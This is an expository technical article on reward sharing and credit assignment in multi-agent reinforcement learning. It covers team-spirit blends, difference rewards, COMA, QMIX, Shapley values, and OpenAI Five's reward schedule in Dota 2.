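Another way to limit the noise is to share all reward among fewer agents. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, tried this in Cleanup, a game where apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. An agent gets a reward of 1 for picking an apple and nothing for cleaning, so a selfish agent stays in the orchard. They divided six agents into teams of equal size, and each team shared all its reward among its members and none with other teams.

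Six independent agents earned little. A single team of six earned much more, but two teams of three and three teams of two did better still. The single team usually settled on four cleaners and two pickers, while the smaller teams had two cleaners and four pickers. Incentives cannot explain the single team's lower score, because its reward was exactly the average for all six agents. It would have earned more by copying the smaller teams, but it did not learn to do so in training. There was some free riding between the smaller teams. With three pairs, one pair only picked apples and relied on the other two to clean.

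In the same paper, thirty agents in five teams played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could see which team their partner belonged to. When cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 2, agents cooperated only with teammates. When it raised the partner's by 5, they also learned to cooperate with outsiders, which incentives alone would not predict, since their own team gained nothing from this in any single round.

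In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) generalize the arrangement with three weights, for an agent's own reward, its team's mean reward and the whole population's mean reward. Some populations whose agents put part of the weight on their own or their team's reward earned over 30% more than populations whose agents were trained only on the population mean.

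Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, explain this through two opposing effects. Sharing can make some actions easier to learn. Suppose visiting one place activates a reward that agents collect at another. A lone agent receives nothing for the first visit and has to connect it to a reward that comes later. If a teammate is already at the second place, the agent receives a share of the reward immediately. But as the team grows, the average reward approaches a constant, and the paper proves that the information it provides about the members' behavior falls toward zero.

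In a small test world of this kind, one agent achieved 25% of the best possible reward and a team of two achieved 67%, but each further agent added less than the one before. In Cleanup and in a foraging game, teams of two to four did best. These experiments used one team at a time, so a larger team also put more agents on the same map, and crowding could explain part of the decline. The agents' movements are better evidence of a learning problem. In a team of four, the two cleaners took different halves of the river, but in a team of six, two of the three cleaners covered the same stretch.

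### When the right incentive is hard to learn from

*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) describes global rewards as noisy, while local rewards are faster to learn from but can lead agents to neglect the common goal. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement* (2026) gives an example from a cooking game in which only one agent can supply ingredients. The agents learned to cooperate when they shared the credit for intermediate steps, but when only the chef who performed each step got the credit, the supplier mostly stopped supplying and the team's return fell almost to zero.

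The noise model can show both sides of the trade-off at once. Put the gate from the apple example in a team of five, so that holding it costs one agent three apples and brings a single teammate six. This pays only when τ is above 0.83. With the same luck as before, the agent needs this many episodes with each action to detect two different things:

| Team spirit (τ) | That a better path brings one extra apple | That holding the gate pays |
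|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 129 | It does not pay |
| 0.85 | 153 | About 4,400 |
| 0.9 | 191 | 260 |
| 0.97 | 288 | 60 |
| 1 | 360 | 40 |

Just above the threshold, the incentive is correct but almost impossible to detect, because the gain from helping barely exceeds what the agent gives up. Raising τ further makes the value of helping clearer but the value of the agent's own work less clear, so at τ = 1 the agent learns fastest about the gate and slowest about its own picking.

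The conflict is worse in large teams if help reaches only one teammate. In a team of a hundred, if τ is high enough to make the gate worth holding, an agent learns its own work at least 26 times more slowly than under individual reward. If holding the gate brought six apples to every teammate, a τ of 0.34 would be enough and the slowdown would almost disappear.

The order in which agents learn skills also matters. Holding the gate is worth nothing until the teammate behind it knows how to pick apples, and agents learn to pick fastest when τ is low. A team may therefore need a low τ to learn the skills that make cooperation worthwhile, but a high τ to end up cooperating.

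## Credit assignment methods that keep the team goal

In a blend, τ controls both how much an agent gains from helping and how noisy its learning signal is. Credit assignment methods separate these effects. They keep the team's total reward, R, as the goal and give each agent its own signal about how much it contributed to R.

### Difference rewards

A difference reward compares what the team earned with what it would have earned if agent i had done something else:

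D_i = R(a_i, a_−i) − R(c_i, a_−i)

Here a_i is agent i's action, a_−i is everyone else's actions, and c_i is a default, which can be an action such as standing still or the agent's absence. Without agent 1, the team would pick 2 apples. If agent 1 holds the gate, the team picks 9, so D_1 is 7. If agent 1 gathers, the team picks 6, so D_1 is 4. Holding the gate instead of gathering raises both D_1 and the team's total by 3.

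The two always change by the same amount because the subtracted term does not depend on agent i's own action, as *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) points out. While the others' actions stay fixed, that term is a constant, and subtracting a constant cannot change which action is best. A different default only changes the constant. If the default is gathering, D_1 is 3 for holding the gate and 0 for gathering, still a difference of 3. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls a reward "factored" if increasing it always benefits the overall system.

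A fully shared reward is also factored, so the advantage of difference rewards is that they can be less noisy. In the previous section's team of five, an agent under full sharing needed 360 episodes with each action to detect one extra apple. If the teammates have the same luck in the comparison as in the actual episode, their harvests cancel out and the agent needs only 72, as it would with individual reward. If the comparison comes from a second run with fresh luck, subtracting it adds that run's noise, and the agent needs 648.

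Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, tested difference rewards with 100 agents. Each agent decided whether to include one imprecise measuring device in a set, and the goal was for the chosen devices' errors to cancel out. Agents trained on the team reward struggled to learn and did worse than a simple greedy search. The aristocrat utility, a version of the difference reward that replaces the fixed default with an average over the actions the agent could have taken, did best. With 1,000 agents, it did up to twenty times better than the greedy search.

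Difference rewards keep some of the problems of a shared reward. Tumer and Wolpert's guarantee covers changes by one agent at a time, so if two agents have settled on a poor arrangement that neither can improve alone, difference rewards leave them there. Difference rewards also would not help the clumsy agent in the corridor, because its early attempts lower the team's total by 1 and so lower its difference reward by 1 as well.

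Difference rewards computed one step at a time can also miss help that lasts. Suppose agent 1 wedges the gate open for good. At every later step, agent 2 picks extra apples whatever agent 1 does at that step, so those apples appear in both terms of the difference and cancel out, and agent 1 gets no credit for them. Comparing the whole episode with one in which agent 1 takes its default action throughout would fix this.

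Computing the subtracted term is often the main obstacle. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that this requires either the complete reward function or a resettable simulator, and that choosing the default action can be difficult. Each agent also needs its own comparison. The same obstacle arises with language models. Zhang (2026) stresses in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that feeding the same text back to a model does not restore the state of its environment.

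### COMA's counterfactual baseline

StarCraft, a war game that many multi-agent researchers use, has randomness that they cannot easily control or replay. Foerster and colleagues therefore replaced the second simulation with a learned estimate, in a method called COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients). During training, a network called a critic estimates Q(s, a), the total future team reward if the agents take the joint action a in state s. The signal for agent i is

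A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(a′ | o_i)·Q(s, (a′, a_−i))

The sum runs over all of agent i's actions a′, and π_i(a′ | o_i) is the probability that the agent takes a′ given what it has observed. The second term, called the counterfactual baseline, is the average value of agent i's actions with the other agents' actions held fixed. It has the same form as the aristocrat utility.

Suppose agent 1 holds the gate 20% of the time and gathers the other 80%. The critic values these actions at 9 and 6, so the baseline is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.6. Holding the gate gets a signal of +2.4 and gathering gets −0.6, so training makes holding more likely.

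The baseline changes as the agent's policy changes, but Foerster and colleagues prove that it does not bias learning. Their proof relies on an agent's action probabilities always adding up to 1. Making one action more likely must make others less likely by the same total amount, so subtracting the same number from every action's value does not change the average update. Since Q includes future rewards, an accurate critic would credit agent 1 for wedging the gate open.

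The critic also has to be practical to train. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and returns one value for each of agent i's ten actions, so it needs ten outputs instead of 100,000.

Foerster and colleagues ran each method 35 times in four small battles. All agents received the same team reward, based on damage, kills and victory. The table shows average win rates for three methods. The middle method has the same kind of critic as COMA, but its baseline averages over every agent's actions, so the effects of teammates' choices remain in the signal.

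| Battle | Independent learners | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 87% |
| 5 marines | 58% | 71% | 81% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 76% | 82% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 19% | 39% | 47% |

The counterfactual baseline helped in every battle, but a central critic with an ordinary baseline was enough to get most of the gain over independent learners. In the last battle, a hand-written rule that moved into range and attacked one enemy at a time won 63% of the time, more than COMA's average.

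Researchers disagree about what limits COMA in larger teams. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) write in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a fully centralized critic becomes impractical to train with more than a handful of agents. Foerster and colleagues found that the bottleneck was the difficulty of exploring with many agents, not the critic.

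### Value factorization in VDN and QMIX

Another approach is to let training divide up the team's value. Value-decomposition networks (VDN), the method that Sunehag and colleagues proposed, give each agent a network that estimates a value Q_i for each of its own actions. Training adjusts these networks so that their sum predicts the team's future reward:

Q_tot = Q_1(o_1, a_1) + … + Q_n(o_n, a_n)

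No agent needs an individual reward, a default action or a second simulation. After training, each agent takes the action with the highest value under its own value function. These choices maximize the sum of the agents' values, so together they form the best joint action according to Q_tot.

A plain sum is a strong restriction. QMIX replaces it with a function that can depend on the state s:

Q_tot = f_s(Q_1, …, Q_n), with ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

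The condition on the right, called monotonicity, means that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's value, so each agent can still choose its own best action separately. QMIX enforces this with a mixing network whose weights are never negative. In StarCraft battles, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues found that QMIX learned faster and performed better than VDN, COMA and independent learners, especially on harder tasks. In the later StarCraft results mentioned in the first section, independent learners with shared parameters matched such methods, so it is less clear how much of this gain requires factorization.

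Monotonicity fails when an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same time, as *QMIX* (2018) acknowledges. The gate is an example. If agent 2 can either pick apples or rest, the team's total is:

| | Agent 2 picks | Agent 2 rests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 gathers | 6 | 4 |
| Agent 1 holds the gate | 9 | 1 |

Agent 1 should hold the gate if agent 2 picks, and gather if agent 2 rests. Neither VDN nor QMIX can represent this, because both must rank agent 1's actions the same way whatever agent 2 does. If all four combinations are equally common in the training data, VDN values agent 1's two actions equally, since each averages 5. Once agent 2 picks more than half the time, VDN values holding the gate more. The restriction is harmless here if agent 2 first learns to pick.

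It can do lasting harm in other games. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two agents each choose from three actions. The team gets 8 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. The paper reports that even when QMIX is given every payoff exactly, its best approximation values both agents choosing A at −12, so the agents choose a pair of actions worth 0.

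This particular example does not show the failure. The approximation given for it has a total squared error of 400, but a monotonic table with 8 for the best pair and −6 everywhere else has an error of 288 and leads to the right choice. The failure does occur if the best pair is worth 6 instead of 8. The monotonic table with the smallest error then gives that pair a value of −8.4, and the agents choose a pair worth 0.

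The problem arises because QMIX gives equal weight to errors on all nine pairs, although only the best pair matters for the final choice. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues therefore give full weight to errors on joint actions that the approximation undervalues and less weight to all other errors. They prove that the approximation always identifies the best joint action if the weight on the other errors is small enough. The proof assumes that the exact value of every joint action is known, but a real training run has to estimate these values.

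### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from the theory of how a group should divide what its members earn together. Let v(C) be the reward that a group C would earn without the other agents. Agent i's credit is

Sh_i = Σ [|C|!(n − |C| − 1)!/n!]·[v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every group C that does not include agent i, and |C| is the number of agents in C. Equivalently, if the agents join the team one at a time in a random order, each agent's credit is the average amount by which its arrival raises the team's reward.

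Two agents can join in two orders. If agent 1 holds the gate, it earns 1 alone, agent 2 earns 2 alone, and together they earn 9. Agent 1 adds 1 if it joins first and 7 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. Agent 2 adds 2 or 8, so its value is 5.

*A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) lists three properties that make this division attractive. An agent that contributes nothing gets no credit, agents that contribute equally get equal credit, and the credits add up to the team's reward. Difference rewards lack the last property. With the gate held, the two agents' difference rewards are 7 and 8, a total of 15 for only nine apples, because each agent gets full credit for the six apples that required both.

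The Shapley value is slow to compute exactly because every possible group of agents needs a value. A team of five has 32 possible groups, counting the empty one, and a team of twenty has about a million. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states that learning so many group values makes existing Shapley methods unstable. Difference rewards need only one comparison per agent, so *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) considers them a practical compromise for language-model teams.

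*Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reduces the computation by sampling a few random orders and training a network to estimate how much an agent adds in each. In a navigation task with three agents, larger samples made learning faster, but a single sample eventually gave nearly the same performance. In the hardest traffic task, with up to twenty cars, the method avoided collisions in 87% of episodes, compared with 85% for COMA and 65% for the better of two independent learners. It had no advantage in the easiest version.

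Wang and colleagues also checked whether the credits were fair in a task where three predators chase one prey. Credit correlated with closeness to the prey at 0.32 under their method and 0.13 under COMA. The higher correlation is weak evidence of fairness, since a predator that cuts off an escape route can contribute from far away.

### The same example under each method

The table shows what each agent receives in the apple example. The difference rewards use the agent's absence as the default.

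| Signal | Agent 1 gathers: agent 1, agent 2 | Agent 1 holds the gate: agent 1, agent 2 | Change for agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward (τ = 0) | 4, 2 | 1, 8 | −3 |
| Blend with τ = 0.5 | 3.5, 2.5 | 2.75, 6.25 | −0.75 |
| Equal sharing (τ = 1) | 3, 3 | 4.5, 4.5 | +1.5 |
| Difference reward | 4, 2 | 7, 8 | +3 |
| Shapley value | 4, 2 | 4, 5 | 0 |

A blended reward matches the team's goal only at τ = 1. At any lower value, some action that helps the team will lower the agent's own reward, as holding the gate does at τ = 0.5. Difference rewards keep the team's goal and give the agent credit for the full gain of 3 apples instead of half. COMA and value factorization also train agents toward the team's total, although critic errors or the limits of the factorization can still lead them to the wrong action.

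The Shapley value gives agent 1 no reason to hold the gate. Half of agent 1's credit depends on what it would earn alone, where holding the gate would lose three apples and help no one. If the gate brought agent 2 five extra apples instead of six, holding it would still gain the team 2, but agent 1's credit would fall from 4 to 3.5. Credits can therefore add up to the team's reward, as individual rewards also do, without keeping the team's goal.

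Wang and colleagues argue that if each agent maximizes its own Shapley value, the team's total reaches its maximum. Their theory assumes that every group acts as well as it can and that merging two groups never lowers their total. For example, if agent 1 is worth 4 alone, agent 2 is worth 2 alone, and the pair is worth 9, their credits are 5.5 and 3.5. Both agents get more in the team than alone, so neither has a reason to leave. But this only explains why agents would join a team that already acts optimally. It does not guarantee that an agent raises its credit by choosing the best action for the team, as the gate example shows. Wang and colleagues also say they cannot guarantee that the merging assumption holds in real applications, so training may reach only a local maximum.

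### What these methods cannot settle

All of these methods measure an agent's contribution to a common goal, so they require the agents to have one. If agents 1 and 2 worked for different owners, agent 1's owner would lose three apples by having agent 1 hold the gate. A more accurate estimate of how much agent 1 helped would not change that loss. A blend with τ between 0 and 1 can at least express a compromise between the two interests.

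Difference rewards can remove one kind of free riding. In the first section, agent 1 slacked under equal sharing because an extra apple took 0.7 in energy and brought it only 0.5. A difference reward gives the agent credit for the whole apple, so the effort is worthwhile. Holmstrom's result does not rule this out, because it applies only when the rewards add up to what the team produced. Here the rewards total 15 apples for a harvest of nine, which works in a simulation but not between real owners.

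A designer who wants a blended reward can make it less noisy by subtracting the blended reward agent i would have received had it taken a default action. This removes much of the noise from teammates' luck, provided that the comparison uses the same random outcomes. The subtraction doesn't change the values of τ at which the agent helps, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action.

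### Credit for a partner's action

Designers often assign credit through shaped rewards, which are extra rewards for intermediate steps. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, had a language model write programs that calculate these rewards for pairs of agents in a cooking game. Both agents also received a shared reward for every soup they delivered. Urgun and Gungor trained new agents on each program and selected programs only by the return from delivered soups, so a program could not be selected just because its extra rewards were easy to earn.

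In a layout called Forced Coordination, the agents can make soup only by handing items to each other. In Coordination Ring, they have to move around a circular corridor without blocking each other. The other two layouts are easier. The model wrote four programs, received the results along with measures of how the agents behaved, and then wrote four more. The table compares the average return from soups under the shared soup reward alone with the return under the best program of each round:

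| Layout | Soup reward alone | Best program, first round | Best program, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

Each soup earns a reward of 20, so in Forced Coordination the agents went from 1.6 to about 5 soups per episode. The largest relative gains came in the two layouts where agents had learned least from the soup reward alone.

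Urgun and Gungor also measured how unevenly each program divided its extra rewards. For two agents with positive rewards, this imbalance is the difference between their totals divided by the sum of the totals, so it is 0 for an even split and 1 if one agent gets everything. Suppose a program gives 6 points when a cook puts an ingredient that its partner supplied into the pot. If the cook gets all 6, the imbalance is 1. A blend with τ = 0.5 would give the cook 4.5 and the supplier 1.5, an imbalance of 0.5. Both agents were needed for the placement, so a difference reward would give each of them 6 and the Shapley value would give each of them 3, making the imbalance 0 in both cases.

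In Forced Coordination, the reward imbalance fell substantially between rounds while the return rose. Urgun and Gungor suggest that the more even rewards guided both roles in a handoff. The programs may also have differed in other ways, so this trend alone does not show how much of the gain came from sharing credit.

A supplier has a reason to help even without extra reward, because it receives the reward for every soup. But that reward comes only after several more steps by both agents, which untrained agents rarely complete. Sharing the credit for a placement would give the supplier an earlier signal, and would therefore mainly prevent laziness rather than free riding. Sharing credit would probably matter much less where each agent can cook alone.

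## Team spirit in OpenAI Five and other game-playing systems

OpenAI's Dota 2 project is the best-known use of a blended reward. Its designers started training with a low τ and raised it as the agents improved, to address the conflict between learning individual skills and learning to cooperate.

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls one character, or hero, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy base. Three lanes guarded by towers connect the two bases. Heroes become stronger by collecting gold and experience, which they get by killing enemy heroes and small computer-controlled units called creeps. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each agent makes about 20,000 decisions in that time.

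In June 2018, OpenAI announced that its agents had begun to beat amateur teams. Two months later, they lost both games at The International, the main annual tournament. In April 2019, the final system beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none, and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. All five heroes ran copies of one network, and an extra input identified the hero each copy controlled.

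### Solo and team events

If an agent were rewarded only for winning, training would have to determine which of its 20,000 decisions had mattered. The designers therefore added shaped rewards for events that players generally consider good or bad. They chose the amounts at the start of the project, based on their knowledge of the game, and changed them little afterwards.

Berner and colleagues label each event "Solo" or "Team". Only the hero concerned receives the reward for a Solo event, such as gaining gold or dying, while every hero on the team receives the full reward for a Team event, such as destroying a tower. Both kinds count toward ρ_i, hero i's reward before blending, so the heroes had some rewards in common even at τ = 0.

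Raising τ spreads individual rewards across the team but leaves rewards that all heroes share equally unchanged. When one hero in a team of five dies, its own ρ falls by 1 and its teammates' ρ doesn't change, so the team mean falls by 0.2. When the team destroys one of the outermost towers, every hero's ρ rises by 2.25, and so does the mean. The table shows what one hero receives for several events.

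| Event | Kind | τ = 0 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hero dies | Solo | −1 | −0.76 | −0.36 | −0.2 |
| A teammate dies | Solo | 0 | −0.06 | −0.16 | −0.2 |
| The hero gains 100 gold | Solo | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| The team destroys an outermost tower | Team | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| The team wins | Team | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Destroying a tower offsets 2.25 of the hero's own deaths at τ = 0 and 11.25 at τ = 1. Its value to the hero in gold rises from 375 to 1,875. The list of rewards stays the same, but raising τ shifts the agents' priorities toward buildings and away from gold and survival.

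The same thing happened in the public goods game, where sharing reduced what the contributor lost but not what it gained. At any τ, a death subtracts 1 from the team's total reward and a tower adds 11.25 (2.25 for each of the five heroes). At τ = 0, a hero's own reward includes the full −1 for its death but only a fifth of the tower's 11.25. At τ = 1, the two events have the same relative weight in its reward as in the team's total.

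This changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose a hero is certain to die if it attacks a tower. Counting only the rewards for the death and the tower, at τ = 0 the attack increases the hero's expected reward if it raises the chance of destroying the tower by more than 44 percentage points. The threshold falls to 16 points at τ = 0.8 and 9 points at τ = 1.

Suppose the hero can save a teammate from certain death by risking its own life. At τ = 0 it gains nothing from the rescue. At τ = 0.3 the rescue raises its expected reward if its risk of dying is below 8%, and at τ = 0.8 if that risk is below 44%. These thresholds are the relative weights on a teammate's reward given earlier for a team of five.

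The designers also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, which made the rewards zero-sum between the teams. They multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by a factor that shrank by 40% every ten minutes, because heroes collect much more late in the game. Neither adjustment changes the relative weight of a death and a tower at the same moment.

### Different schedules in different runs

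Accounts of the project give different values for τ, partly because they describe different training runs. In the post that announced the system, OpenAI (2018) said τ rose from 0 to 1 over training. *Dota Reward Function* (dfarhi, 2018), a technical note from the same summer, gives 0.2 at the start and 0.97 at the end, so the values in the post were probably rounded.

The run that beat the world champions began on June 30, 2018 and continued for almost ten months. Berner and colleagues report that its τ went from 0.3 to 1.0. They then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch using the final version of the game and code. Its τ went from 0.3 to 0.8.

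| Training run | τ at start | τ at end | Own deaths worth one outermost tower at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 note | 0.2 | 0.97 | 10 |
| OpenAI Five, 2018–2019 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 11.25 |
| Rerun, 2019 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 6.25 |

According to the note, the value started low to help agents connect rewards with their own actions. The high final value was meant to stop them from pursuing their own reward at their teammates' expense.

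Rerun's team spirit stayed at 0.3 for the first 13 days, then rose to 0.8 over a day or two. The designers planned to raise it to 1.0 but stopped training once Rerun had overtaken the original system. By then Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, so full reward sharing was not necessary to reach that level of play.

This doesn't show that 0.8 is a better final value than 1.0, because the runs differed in other ways. The original run had spent months on older versions of the game while its designers repeatedly altered the network, whereas Rerun had the final setup from the start. Berner and colleagues changed settings in the original run when progress stalled and don't claim that their choices were optimal. Stopping at 0.8 may still have one advantage. Under the noise model described earlier, an agent needs far fewer samples to improve its own work at τ = 0.8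 than at τ = 1.

### The comparison in early training

Berner and colleagues also trained agents with different values of τ and compared how quickly they improved. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which a random agent scores 0 and an agent rated about 8.3 points above its opponent wins 80% of games. A hand-written program for the game scores about 100.

At first, agents with τ = 0 did best. Those with τ = 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them, and by ratings of 150 and 175, agents with τ = 0.5 were progressing fastest. This fits the idea that agents benefit from individual reward while learning the basics and from some reward sharing after that.

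The experiment did not test whether full sharing is best for skilled agents. Berner and colleagues hypothesize that it is, reasoning that τ = 1 optimizes the reward they want. The highest rating in their comparison was 175, while Rerun was already at 210 when its τ began to rise. They also compared only fixed values of τ, so the results don't show how much gradually increasing τ helps compared with holding it at 0.5.

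They attribute the early advantage of low τ to a less noisy learning signal. This is plausible, but the comparison measured playing skill rather than noise, and changing τ also changed the agents' goals. At τ = 0, a beginner has much more reason to stay alive and gather gold, relative to destroying towers, than at τ = 0.5, and those might be better priorities for a beginner.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by multiplying the Team rewards by 1 − 0.8τ, the same factor by which blending reduces a hero's weight on its own Solo rewards. A tower would then offset 2.25 of the hero's own deaths at every τ. If low τ still gave faster early progress, the shift in priorities between towers and survival could not explain it.

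Berner and colleagues also trained agents without shaped rewards, rewarding them only for winning or losing. All five teammates then receive the same reward whatever τ is, so this run gives some evidence about learning from a fully shared reward. The agents reached a rating of 155 and consistently beat the hand-written program, though they needed far more training than agents with shaped rewards. They played the opening less well but learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game.

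Agents learned to cooperate even with a shared reward from the start. Progress was slow, but it is unclear how much the shared reward contributed, because this run also removed nearly all the intermediate feedback and counted rewards over a much longer period.

### Stolen kills and selfless play

The best-known description of the agents at low τ comes from a news report, *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team* (Gershgorn, 2018), which said that bots rewarded for their own results "learned to act selfishly and steal kills from each other". A player steals a kill by landing the final blow on an enemy that a teammate has nearly defeated, and collects the gold for it.

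The formula explains why this would happen. Suppose a kill is worth x in individual reward, and either of two teammates could take it. A hero receives (1 − τ + τ/5)x if it takes the kill and (τ/5)x if its teammate does, a difference of (1 − τ)x. The incentive to steal the kill is therefore largest at τ = 0, falls to 3% of that at τ = 0.97, and disappears at τ = 1, where a hero should leave the kill to whichever teammate can make better use of the gold.

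According to Gershgorn, the bots began to work together when OpenAI raised τ. Brooke Chan, an engineer on the project, said they started "caring more about team fighting, and saving one another". We would expect the rescues from the risk thresholds. But the evidence is anecdotal and doesn't include counts of stolen kills or rescues at different values of τ. The agents were also becoming more skilled as τ rose, and a rescue takes skill as well as a reason to attempt it.

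Team fights are an even less reliable sign of a high τ. Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five favored large group fights early in training, when its τ would still have been low. At one stage, all five heroes tended to stay together in a single lane, which brought more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. The designers then assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalized them for leaving, although this made little difference in a later test. Agents can evidently learn to stay in a group because each does better that way.

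By June 2018, people who watched or played with the bots were describing them as selfless. In OpenAI's announcement, the commentator Blitz compared them to "five selfless players". In The Verge's *AI bots trained for 180 years a day to beat humans*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said the bots were willing to "sacrifice a lane or abandon a hero for the greater good". He also described a person who took over one of the five heroes for fun and felt very well supported by the other four.

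A hero may sacrifice itself even when τ is low. At τ = 0, it still gains from dying for a tower if the tower is likely enough to fall, because the reward of 2.25 is larger than the penalty for dying. Abandoning a teammate is even weaker evidence of a high τ, since at τ = 0 a teammate's death does not reduce the other heroes' rewards. Better evidence would be a hero giving up its own gold or safety for something that rewards only a teammate.

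OpenAI raised team spirit (τ) over the course of training. During a match against people, the agents followed what they had already learned and had no reward to blend. The Verge, however, wrote that team spirit increased during each match, so that the bots moved from individual goals to shared ones.

This may also explain why the bots could play alongside people. In April 2019, OpenAI reported that the final system had "a rudimentary ability to be a teammate with humans", although it had trained only against other bots. The agents had learned to help the other four heroes on their team. Those habits could still be useful when a person controlled one of the heroes, as long as that person played somewhat like the bots.

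Irpan (2018), in *dota 2 five*, a researcher's commentary on the announcement, was surprised that the agents had no way to communicate and called team spirit the only direct encouragement for teamwork. But the rewards for buildings also encouraged it, since they went to every hero even at τ = 0. Apart from reward, the heroes could coordinate more easily because they shared parameters and saw nearly the same information, and because the final network combined part of each copy's processed observations with those of the other four. Without a run that changes only τ, nobody can tell how much of the teamwork came from team spirit.

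### A random τ and a leftover input

Soon after they began using team spirit, the designers tried choosing τ at random from four values for each training game. They gave the network an input of 128 numbers that identified the current value, so it could learn to play differently in selfish and selfless games. They hoped this variety would encourage the agents to explore. After a short period they decided it wasn't helping and went back to a single value. The trial was too short to show much about what longer training with a random τ would do.

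The project used methods called "surgery" to alter a network partway through training without losing what it had learned. These methods could add parts more easily than remove them, so the designers kept the input and fixed it to one of its four entries. That entry's 128 numbers no longer carried information about τ, but training continued to adjust them along with the other parameters. Mathematically, they served the same purpose as constants already in the network.

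Later, while investigating a failed surgery, a team member set all 128 numbers to zero. The altered agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one. When Berner and colleagues changed the numbers in random directions instead, the agent always got worse, and they could not explain why zero was special.

They do suggest why training had missed the improvement. The altered agent won more often, but its shaped reward was about the same. Once the enemy's average is subtracted, the reward for the result itself is 5 for a win and −5 for a loss. Raising the win rate from 50% to 55% therefore adds only 0.5 per game, as much as an extra 83 gold per hero at the start of the game. A slightly worse result on gold or health could easily cancel it.

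By this time the input was unrelated to the value of τ, so the episode is not evidence for or against sharing reward. It weakens the argument that τ = 1 is best because it optimizes the reward the designers want, though. Setting τ to 1 gives all teammates the same reward, but that reward can still differ from winning.

### Divine Rapier

When the designers trained Rerun, they were also surprised to see the agents' average reward and rating fall as the agents began to use an item called Divine Rapier. The item falls to the ground when its owner dies, and any hero, ally or enemy, can then pick it up. When the designers repeated the experiment without the item, the rating continued to rise.

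The original OpenAI Five had used Divine Rapier without this problem. Berner and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. They added the item to the original run on November 28, 2018, after τ had reached 1, whereas Rerun had it from the start and its τ never went above 0.8. They conjecture that an item that changes hands makes rewards vary more from game to game, so the network cannot learn to predict them reliably.

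They don't explain how a high τ would help, but the blending formula suggests a way. Suppose a hero drops the item and an ally picks it up, so that the first hero's later reward falls by x and the ally's rises by x. The first hero's blended reward then falls by (1 − τ)x, which is 0.7x at τ = 0.3, 0.2x at τ = 0.8, and zero at τ = 1. As with agents competing for the same apples, sharing removes noise because the two changes cancel out.

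The cancellation happens only when an ally picks up the item. If an enemy takes it, the whole team is worse off, whatever the value of τ.

Another possible explanation is that the original agents, which had trained for five months before they encountered Divine Rapier, were already skilled enough to use it well, while Rerun's agents had to learn about it along with everything else. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to introduce the item at the same level of skill under different values of τ. The published experiments only compare Rerun with and without the item.

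### Teamwork rewards in other large game systems

Weights comparable to τ are hard to find in other large game systems. The Megaverse experiments described earlier used the same formula in much smaller tasks, and systems for Capture the Flag and simulated soccer let the training process adjust the rewards. Several other projects encouraged teamwork without using such a weight.

The closest counterpart to OpenAI Five is Tencent's system for Honor of Kings, a similar game for two teams of five. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes agents that won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams and 97.7% of 642,047 matches against top-ranked public players. Like OpenAI Five, the system used one set of network parameters for all heroes.

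The paper lists the rewards in detail but gives no weight for mixing individual and team reward. It also doesn't specify whether one hero or the whole team receives the reward for attacking a turret, the game's equivalent of a tower. Tencent's researchers may have trained without an explicit τ, or they may have shared reward in some way without reporting it.

Their list gives a hero 1 for killing an enemy and also 1 for an assist, which means helping a teammate make the kill. OpenAI's table has no separate reward for assists. Equal rewards give a hero that has already helped in a fight less incentive to compete for the final blow, though any extra gold that comes with the kill could still be an incentive. This reduces conflict between teammates over kills without changing the rest of the reward, while raising τ changes the reward for every Solo event at once.

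The system also made rewards easier to learn from by dividing them by type. Its network separately predicted future reward from gathering resources, kills and deaths, damage, attacking buildings, and winning, then combined the five predictions into a weighted sum. Tencent's researchers found that separate predictions improved the agents' rating. Dividing rewards this way can show whether an unexpected reward came from gold or from a building, but not which teammate was responsible.

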